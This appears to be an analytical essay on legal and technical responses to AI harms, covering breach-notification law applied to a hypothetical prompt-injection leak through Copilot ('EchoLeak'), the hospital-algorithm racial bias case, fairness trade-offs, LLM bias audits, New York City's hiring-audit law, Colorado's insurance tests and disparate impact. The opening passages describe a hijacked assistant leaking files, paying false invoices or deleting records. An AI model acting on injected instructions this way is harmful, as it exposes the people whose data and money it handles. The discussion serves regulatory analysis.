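Data protection law differs in that its security duty applies even if nothing goes wrong. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate" security, taking account of the risk, the cost and the state of the art. A regulator can order changes or impose a fine before any data is stolen. The duty does not specify a method or an acceptable failure rate, so in practice it resembles negligence law, except that no harm is required. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against poor security that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury. The EU's AI Act adds a cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems.

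Suppose that EchoLeak had exposed a file of 300 patients' names and diagnoses at a clinic in Germany. The GDPR distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic would normally be the controller of its own files, and Microsoft the processor. Under the rules in force in 2025, events would have gone as follows:

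1. Microsoft would have had to tell the clinic without undue delay once it became aware of the breach.
2. The clinic would then have had 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. (The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this to 96 hours and to limit it to high-risk breaches.)
3. Because leaked diagnoses pose a high risk to the people concerned, the clinic would also have had to tell the patients.

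Failing to secure data or to give notice of a breach can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 2% would be more than US$5 billion. The patients could also claim compensation, but only for damage caused by a violation of the regulation. In a 2023 case about the theft of millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. The court also ruled that fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage.

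This arrangement suits prompt injection fairly well. Patients could not reconstruct what happened inside Copilot, and they would not have to, because the burden of proof is on the clinic. But the clinic would need evidence about Microsoft's filters and repairs that only Microsoft has. Microsoft would be liable as processor only if it had broken its own duties under the regulation or ignored the clinic's instructions.

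Duties in the United States depend on the state and the type of data. Every state has a breach notification law, which typically covers a person's name combined with something like a Social Security or bank account number. A vendor that holds the data must tell the business that owns it, and that business must tell the people affected. Since January 2026, California has given that business 30 days to do so. California also lets people claim a fixed sum, roughly US$100 to US$800 each, without proving a financial loss when certain unencrypted data is stolen because a business failed to maintain reasonable security. For a leak affecting 10,000 people, the total would be between US$1 million and US$8 million, which makes a lawsuit worthwhile even when individual losses are too small to justify one.

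Much of what a hijacked assistant could do falls outside these laws. If Copilot had leaked only a product design or a draft merger agreement, with no personal data in it, the customer would have had to rely mainly on its contract with Microsoft, and such contracts usually cap the vendor's liability. A hijacked agent that pays a false invoice may cause a large loss without disclosing any data. If it deletes customer records, that is a breach under the GDPR, which covers destruction and alteration, but most American state laws cover only unauthorised access or acquisition.

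Notification deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of a breach, so a company that investigates thoroughly has more to report than one that keeps poor records, which may never have to notify anyone. The GDPR partly corrects this by letting authorities treat inadequate monitoring as a security failure in itself. For an assistant, adequate monitoring would at least mean recording which documents it read before each answer and which outside addresses the software contacted afterwards.

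## A hospital algorithm: repairing bias by technical means

Bias is easier to measure than prompt injection. The best-documented case of bias is a commercial program that American hospitals used in the 2010s to pick patients for extra care. Researchers found that the program favoured White patients over equally sick Black patients and traced the bias to one design choice. They then worked with the manufacturer on a change that removed most of the bias in tests.

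### The algorithm and the gap

Care-management programmes give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to predict which patients will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them.

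Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score. To estimate how many people this affected, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

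The program did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of need. The program was fair as a forecast of cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the gap probably had other causes, such as transport, time off work, distrust of medicine, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. Because Black patients received less care for the same illness, an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate how ill they were.

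Cost was also the normal choice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, so the choice was easy to defend.

### Changing the predicted quantity

The quantity that a model learns to predict is its label. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race, and varied only the label. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

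| Label | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it flagged. The new model was worse at identifying expensive patients but better at identifying sick ones, which is presumably the purpose of a programme for sick patients.

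The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. That reduction comes from rescoring existing data, so it doesn't measure how many more Black patients later got a nurse. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to build the change into a future version.

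Human review had corrected much less of the bias. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same group would have made it 26.9%. Human review barely worked here, which is a problem for any law that relies on it to catch this kind of bias.

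### Where bias enters and what can remove it

Developers call the removal of such skews "debiasing". The right method depends on where the bias came in:

| Stage | How bias can enter | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The data contain too few people from one group | Reweight the data |
| Label | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one | Change the label |
| Objective | Training rewards average accuracy, which the largest group dominates | Constrain the training |
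| Threshold | One cut-off produces different errors in different groups | Adjust the cut-off |
| Use | People apply the output badly or in the wrong setting | Change the procedure around the model |

Reweighting makes some records count for more. If a group makes up 20% of patients but only 10% of the training data, the developer can give each of its records about double weight. This would not have helped the hospital, because extra weight on Black patients' records would have taught the program to predict their low costs even more accurately.

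A developer can constrain training by adding a penalty that grows with some gap between groups, which narrows the gap but makes the model a little less accurate. The hospital algorithm's errors in predicting cost were already similar between groups, so a penalty on that gap would have changed little. A penalty on differences in illness between groups at the same score would have worked better, but it requires data on illness, and a developer who has that data can simply train the model to predict illness instead of cost.

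Adjusting thresholds is easier because it leaves the model unchanged. The hospital could have set a lower cut-off for Black patients so that more of them qualified. But among Black patients, the algorithm would still have ranked costlier patients above sicker ones. The method also requires the user to know each person's race and act on it, and US law has banned race-specific cut-offs on employment tests since 1991.

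Deleting race from the data is the first fix most people think of. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and point out that the remaining data usually reflect the same history. The hospital program, for example, was biased even though it was never given patients' race.

Bias that arises when a model is used is the hardest for a developer to address. Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out of Context* that a model can be fair in one setting and unfair in another, which is a problem for companies that sell one AI service to thousands of customers. Users may also accept outputs without much scrutiny, which Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, call automation bias.

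### Why a fix cannot choose its own goal

All of these methods bring some number closer to equality between groups, and somebody has to decide which number. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that sensible choices can be incompatible. Her example was COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as White ones (45% against 23% in her analysis). Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides were right, because of an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into "flagged" and "not flagged":

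FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who have the outcome that the tool predicts, such as reoffending.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags anyway.

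The identity is just counting. Take two groups of 2,000 people and a tool with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People with the outcome | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged (a fifth of all flags) | 175 | 70 |
| People without the outcome | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

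In both groups, a flagged person is equally likely to have the outcome, and the tool misses the same share of people who have it. But people without the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

Any way of closing that gap creates another difference between the groups. To lower group A's false positive rate to 4.4% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, the tool would have to miss 82.5% of the people in group A who have the outcome. Raising group B's rate to 17.5% without missing more people than before would leave only half of group B's flags correct. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes.

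Which error matters most depends on what a flag leads to. A flag that leads to jail harms people who are wrongly flagged, while one that leads to help from a nurse leaves out the people the tool missed. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the hospital case also supports her view. The program passed a test of equal accuracy when the outcome measured was cost but failed when it was illness, and no calculation could have determined which measure the hospital ought to care about.

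A good reply to the theorem is that nobody needs exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences between groups and found many models that came close to equality on all three measures, even when base rates differed moderately. They confirmed this on five real datasets. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 datasets in which the conflict was also smaller in practice than the theorem suggests.

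Bell and colleagues add that the conflict often eases when the tool can select only a few people, and the identity helps to explain why. Suppose the tool in the example flags so few people that it misses 75% of those with the outcome in each group, while 80% of its flags are still correct. The false positive rates fall to 6.3% and 1.6%, so the gap shrinks from 13 percentage points to less than five, but one rate is still four times the other. The tool would pass a rule that allowed a five-point difference but fail one that compared the two rates as a ratio. The reply therefore removes much of the mathematical difficulty, but a legislature must still decide what to measure and how much difference to tolerate.

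### Tests of language models in hiring, lending and medicine

The hospital program made one kind of prediction from one kind of data. A language model has no single label that a developer could replace, and its bias varies with the model and the task.

In hiring, the direction of bias has changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, using about 24,000 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. The researchers suspect that later training first overcorrected the bias and then brought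 models closer to neutral. They regard a gap in either direction as unfair.

Other tests give less reassuring results. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from wording, since the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female ones words like "empathetic". When the researchers made the wording identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

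Two tests of the same model can disagree. *FAIRE* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B marked down Black and Asian résumés, but Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in that model. The tests used different résumés and different questions, so both results may be correct.

In lending, the largest gaps come from small models. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications, presenting each application twice with the same finances but a different neighbourhood. Three of the models rejected the application significantly more often when the neighbourhood had a large minority population. The widest gap in rejection rates was 54.7% against 34.0%, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The fourth model had almost no gap in its decisions, but when it rejected both versions it tended to give more reasons for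 the minority one, a difference that an audit counting only approvals would have missed. More reasons leave the applicant with more to fix before reapplying.

Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the description of the patient's background. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises their 2025 study, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, also found biases that varied with the task and the model.

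None of these studies tested the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026, which may do better. Still, the results give hospitals or employers little reason to assume that a model that passed one test will pass another.

### Whether debiasing survives a change of context

The simplest way to try to reduce a language model's bias is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this works in simple tests but fails in more realistic ones. Given a bare résumé and an anti-bias instruction, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The gap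 for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an employer who read it would have seen no sign of bias. In Agarwal and colleagues' study of mortgages, telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood or obey fair-lending law didn't reliably narrow the gaps, and some anti-bias instructions widened them.

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's internal calculations. They ran the model on texts about people from two groups, averaged its internal activity for each group, and took the difference between the averages as the "direction" in which the model represents race or sex. While the model read a résumé, they reset its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. Bias stayed below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network.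 The edits lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

This is the best evidence here that a technical fix can keep working when the context changes, although every context was a form of hiring. The fix requires access to the model's internals, so an employer can apply it to an open model, but only the developer can apply it to a closed one.

Other methods have less predictable effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four of them on ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often worsened another, such as religious bias. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Fairness penalties in training generally reduced these models' bias, but how much remained depended on the settings used to generate text, which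 a deployer might change without thinking about bias.

### How the bias came to light

The repair to the hospital algorithm was purely technical and required no new statistical method. Discovering that the algorithm needed repair was harder, because it had passed the industry's own accuracy test, much as the early airbags had passed theirs, and it did not use race as an input.

The algorithm would have passed an outcome-based rule that covered only selection rates. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the program selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. By the impact ratio, it appeared to favour Black patients. But they were much sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and should have made up an even larger share of those selected. The researchers found the bias by comparing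 how ill Black and White patients were at the same score. This required scores, health records and race for the same patients, and outsiders rarely get all three.

This suggests that technical fixes and outcome-based law are partly complementary. Only a technical change could have removed the bias, but the manufacturer had no reason to make one until somebody measured the right result. The label experiments also matter for discrimination law, where some cases depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. One was available here, and the manufacturer could have found it. It confirmed the bias on its own data after the researchers pointed it out, so it could have run the same comparison earlier.

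## New York City's hiring audits and Colorado's insurance tests

New York City and Colorado have tried to make companies routinely compare their results between groups, without waiting for outside researchers to find a gap. New York City requires this comparison for automated hiring tools but lets employers ignore the result. Colorado has drafted but not adopted a test that would require life insurers to act on a bad result.

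### What New York City requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, though the employer doesn't have to provide one.

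Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an auditor is not independent if it helped to build, distribute or use the tool, or if it is employed by, or has a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then uses those rates to calculate impact ratios. The audit does not cover age or disability, or whether the people the tool picks turn out to be good at the job.

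An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Each day can count as a new violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year but notes that the law is unclear about whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant.

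### Working out the ratio

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for jobs through a screening tool, which passes 200 of the men (20%) and 112 of the women (14%). The impact ratio for women is 14/20, or 0.70. Federal guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a sign of possible discrimination. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below it does not decide a court case.

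Under Local Law 144, the employer must publish the 0.70 ratio but may keep using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require anyone to fix the tool, so it isn't an outcome-based rule, even though it requires an outcome to be measured. *Null Compliance* reconstructs the reasoning behind the law: job seekers would avoid employers with bad figures, and employers would then demand better tools. A published ratio of 0.70 could also help a rejected applicant sue under other laws.

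When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This may reveal little if the employer interviews only the top 5%, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

Small samples are a bigger problem. With 1,000 men and 800 women, a gap as large as the one above would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand if the tool treated both sexes alike. If the tool passed 25 of 125 men and 14 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four. The rule does not require the auditor to report how often chance would produce the gap. In the city's sample audit, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789, and selecting one more would have raised the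 ratio to 0.90.

The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* found that published audits omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. A percentage is an odd cut-off, because statistical reliability depends on the number of people. An auditor may leave out a group of 19,000 in a pool of a million applicants, which is easily large enough to measure, but must include a group of four in a pool of 168.

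The city's second illustration has exactly such a group: four Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. Their rate of 75% ties for the highest, so it helps to set the benchmark for everyone else. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the benchmark would have been 100%, and the ratio for White men would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.35 without any change in how the tool treated them. (The auditor does have to publish the size and selection rate of any group it leaves out, so a determined reader can calculate the missing ratio.)

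Applicants can also decline to state their race or sex. In the first illustration, 250 of 2,821 applicants, or 9%, did so. The audit must report their number but leaves them out of the ratios. If people who decline fare differently from people who answer, the published ratios are wrong by an amount that nobody can calculate.

The result also depends on which applicants the auditor compares. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, and the rule lets employers pool their records and rely on one audit. Suppose the employer whose ratio was 0.70 uses the same tool as a larger employer, which passes 1,800 of 9,000 men and 1,600 of 8,000 women, or 20% of each. The pooled ratio is 0.97, and the first employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data.

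Pooling different jobs can have the opposite effect. A tool might pass half of all applicants for warehouse work and a tenth of all applicants for engineering, whether they are men or women. If 800 of 1,000 men apply for warehouse work, 800 of 1,000 women apply for engineering, and the rest apply for the other job, the tool passes 420 men and 180 women. The women's pass rate is then 0.43 times the men's, even though the rates are equal within each job. No choice of pool includes people who didn't apply because an advertisement or a long online test put them off.

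### Few audits, and what their absence means

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in the autumn of 2023. They searched 391 employers' websites for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each, and found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in shops or warehouses.

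The data don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that ranks applicants by the tool's score needs an audit, while one that uses the same tool but gives its score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion doesn't. Nobody outside the company can see those weights, and the employer itself decides whether the law covers its use of the tool.

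The researchers call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, because the employer may not use a tool at all, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have commissioned an audit and not published the result. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another used automated tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law changed that employer's behavior, but not clearly for the better, since no law makes employers publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

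Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.80. Fair tools might explain this, but selective publication seems more likely to me. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law requires publication without setting a standard for the results, which gives employers a motive to hide bad ones. A posted ratio of 0.70 is evidence for anyone who wants to sue, while withholding it risks a modest fine that the city was not known to have imposed on anyone. *Null Compliance* could not prove that employers were hiding bad results.

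Later searches did not find many more audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

### Enforcement so far

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Both groups reviewed public documents, so employers' discretion over whether the law covers them cannot explain the difference.

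The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the period (Hoodline, 2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Better call handling would help, but complaints would still be a poor way to enforce this law, because a rejected applicant who has seen no notice has no particular reason to suspect that a tool was involved.

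In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first".

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described his early priorities as hidden fees, subscriptions and couriers' pay, and did not cover hiring tools. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described the department's bigger budget, new research and analytics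 division and interest in algorithmic decisions, and advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. It is not clear that any of this has yet led to a fine under Local Law 144.

Connecticut has since passed a law on hiring tools that draws on New York City's and takes effect in October 2027. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, point out that the law requires notices to applicants but no bias audit. If someone brings a discrimination claim, a court may consider the employer's own anti-bias testing.

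### Colorado's proposed test for life insurers

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in 2021, targets unfair discrimination by insurers that use outside data about consumers, or algorithms built on it. The data include credit scores, shopping habits, social media activity and education. The protected characteristics include race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and gender identity. The statute leaves the details to the state's insurance regulator, the Colorado Division of Insurance, which published a draft test for life insurers in September 2023, titled *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*.

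The draft covers only race and ethnicity. Each year, an insurer that uses outside data would have to:

1. Estimate the race or ethnicity of every applicant, as Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or White.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with that of White applicants. The insurer may adjust for the type and size of the policy and for the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. If a difference is statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) and amounts to at least five percentage points, the insurer must go to step 4.
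3. Compare the premiums that each group pays per $1,000 of cover, with the same adjustments. If a difference is statistically significant and the group's rate is at least 5% above the average for all policies, the insurer must again go to step 4.
4. Find out which items of outside data contribute to the difference, and "immediately take reasonable steps" to correct any that do.

The insurer would then report the results, the correction and any further tests to the regulator. An insurer that failed to comply could face civil penalties or lose its licence. The draft prescribes the test in detail but not the correction, so an insurer could drop a data source, retrain its model or change how it uses the output. This makes the draft much closer to an outcome-based rule than New York City's law is.

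A five-point threshold and a four-fifths threshold flag different disparities. If an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 73% of Hispanic applicants, the ratio is 0.81, which satisfies the four-fifths guideline, but the 17-point gap exceeds the five-point threshold. If an employer selects 5% of men and 2% of women, the gap is only three points, but the ratio of 0.40 fails the four-fifths guideline. Each threshold is reasonable in its own setting, since a difference in points is more informative where most people succeed and a ratio is more informative where most fail.

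The draft handles small samples better than New York City's rule, because it requires further testing only when a gap is statistically significant as well as large. But this also lets smaller insurers have larger gaps without further testing. An insurer that approves 900 of 1,000 White applicants and 85 of 100 Black applicants has a five-point gap, but with so few Black applicants the gap is not significant, and testing stops. An insurer ten times the size with the same rates would have to continue.

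The draft's premium test can understate the gap between groups because it compares a group's rate with the average for all policies, and a large group that pays more raises that average. Suppose 60% of policyholders are White and pay $2.00 per $1,000 of cover, while 40% are Hispanic and pay $2.16. The Hispanic group pays 8% more than the White group but only 4.7% more than the overall average of $2.064, so the insurer passes.

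### Estimating race from names and addresses

Insurers generally don't ask applicants about their race, so the draft tells them to infer it with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The method starts from the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for the first name and the place of residence:

P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

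For example, suppose an applicant is either Black or White and has a surname shared by equal numbers of Black and White people. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, but a White person is four times as likely as a Black person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weight for Black is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, and the weight for White is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is therefore 1 / (1 + 2), or one in three.

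This avoids New York City's problem of blank answers, but it introduces errors. The draft codes race as a set of yes-or-no variables and does not explain how to convert a one-in-three probability into a yes or a no. An insurer that picks the most likely group would record this applicant and every similar one as White, although a third of them are Black.

Random errors of this kind make gaps look smaller. Suppose 70% of the applicants labelled Black are Black, 5% of those labelled White are Black, and everyone else is White. If the errors are unrelated to who gets approved, the measured gap will be 65% of the true one (0.70 minus 0.05). A true gap of seven points would appear as about 4.6, so the insurer would pass the test.

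The errors are probably not random, though, because the method is more likely to label a Black applicant White if they live in a mostly White neighbourhood. If such applicants are also better off and easier to approve, the test partly compares neighbourhoods and could overstate the gap between races. The draft sets no limit on the error rate and does not require insurers to estimate it.

### Tracing a gap to its source

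In step 4, the insurer builds two statistical models of its own decisions. Both include all the data it used, and the second also includes estimated race. Suppose a credit score is partly a proxy for race. Its weight in the first model reflects both its own effect and the effect of race. Adding race to the second model accounts for some of that combined effect, so the weight on the credit score changes. The draft treats such a change in a data item's weight as proof that the item is unfairly discriminatory.

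The idea is sensible, but under the draft "any difference" is enough to fail, however small. Adding a variable to a model nearly always shifts the other weights a little, so almost every item of outside data that reached this step would fail, and the earlier thresholds would in effect determine the result.

The test is also lenient because only outside data can fail it, and the draft classes medical history, criminal convictions and the income stated on an application as traditional factors. If one of those caused a ten-point gap, the draft would require the insurer to run the extra analysis but not to change that factor. The test does not take into account whether an item helps to predict when people die, which is the usual justification for using it in life insurance, so an item could be a good predictor and still fail. Whether that would be right depends on which idea of fairness the state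 prefers, and the hospital case showed that this choice cannot be made on statistical grounds.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the state's aim but asked the regulator to consider other points about the test's design. In June 2024, the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade association, presented its own version of the test (Willkie, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025).

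### What is in force in Colorado

| Measure | Insurance it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 21-169 | Life, auto, homeowners and health, among others | Enacted in 2021 |
| Regulation 10-1-1, on governance | Life since 2023; private passenger auto and health benefit plans since October 2025 | In force |
| Quantitative test | Life only | Draft of September 2023, not adopted |

Regulation 10-1-1 is a management-based rule. According to LexBlog's summary, it requires insurers to document the principles that govern their use of outside data and algorithms, as part of a wider framework for managing the risk. Auto and health insurers have had to show evidence of compliance on request since July 2026. The statute covers homeowners insurance, but this regulation does not.

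Colorado's regulation solves one of New York City's problems by requiring every insurer in the covered lines to file something. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *DRAFT Proposed Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001* explains that an insurer that uses no outside data has to attest to that. An insurer could still attest falsely, but one that files nothing is clearly out of compliance. New York City could easily do the same by making employers state whether they use a hiring tool and, if they think the law does not apply, why.

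Regulation 10-1-1 also requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing for discrimination in an annual report. The regulator has suspended that requirement because it has never adopted a standard for the tests. It renewed the suspension for life, auto and health insurers on 10 June 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Until the regulator adopts a test, no Colorado insurance rule sets a maximum allowable gap between racial groups.

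## Mobley v. Workday: liability for unequal results

An older American doctrine, disparate impact, can make a company pay for an unequal result, which New York City's audit law and Colorado's insurance rules do not. Under this doctrine, a neutral practice is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court first recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements kept out far more Black applicants than White ones, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that the theory later spread to housing and credit. In 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination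 by race or sex.

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether the doctrine applies to a company that makes hiring software as well as to the employers that use it. Nearly four years after the case began, the court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

### How a disparate impact claim works

Suppose a delivery company's screening tool marks down anyone who has spent more than six months out of work. It passes 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women. A rejected woman who sues under Title VII would argue the case in three steps:

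1. She identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity. The gap between 40% and 24% is far too large to be chance. To tie it to the penalty for time out of work, her expert reruns the tool without the penalty, and the women's rate rises to 36%.
2. The employer then has to show that the penalty is job-related and necessary to the business. It might prove that drivers with long gaps are twice as likely to quit within a year. If it has no such evidence, it loses.
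3. If the employer succeeds, she can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Perhaps asking applicants which shifts they can work predicts early departures equally well, and passes 390 men and 350 women.

The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to reject women. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* describes the business necessity defence as the limit on this liability. The doctrine is therefore an outcome-based rule with a defence. It is stricter than negligence, because a careful employer still loses if it can't justify its practice, but less strict than strict liability, because an employer with a good justification may owe nothing even for a large gap in results.

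The third step matters more for software than it did for diploma requirements because a developer can train hundreds of versions of a model and compare them. Bell and colleagues found that many nearly equal versions often exist. But the applicant has to find the alternative, and the developer holds the data and the model. Title VII also leaves it unclear whether an employer that never looked for an alternative has "refused" one.

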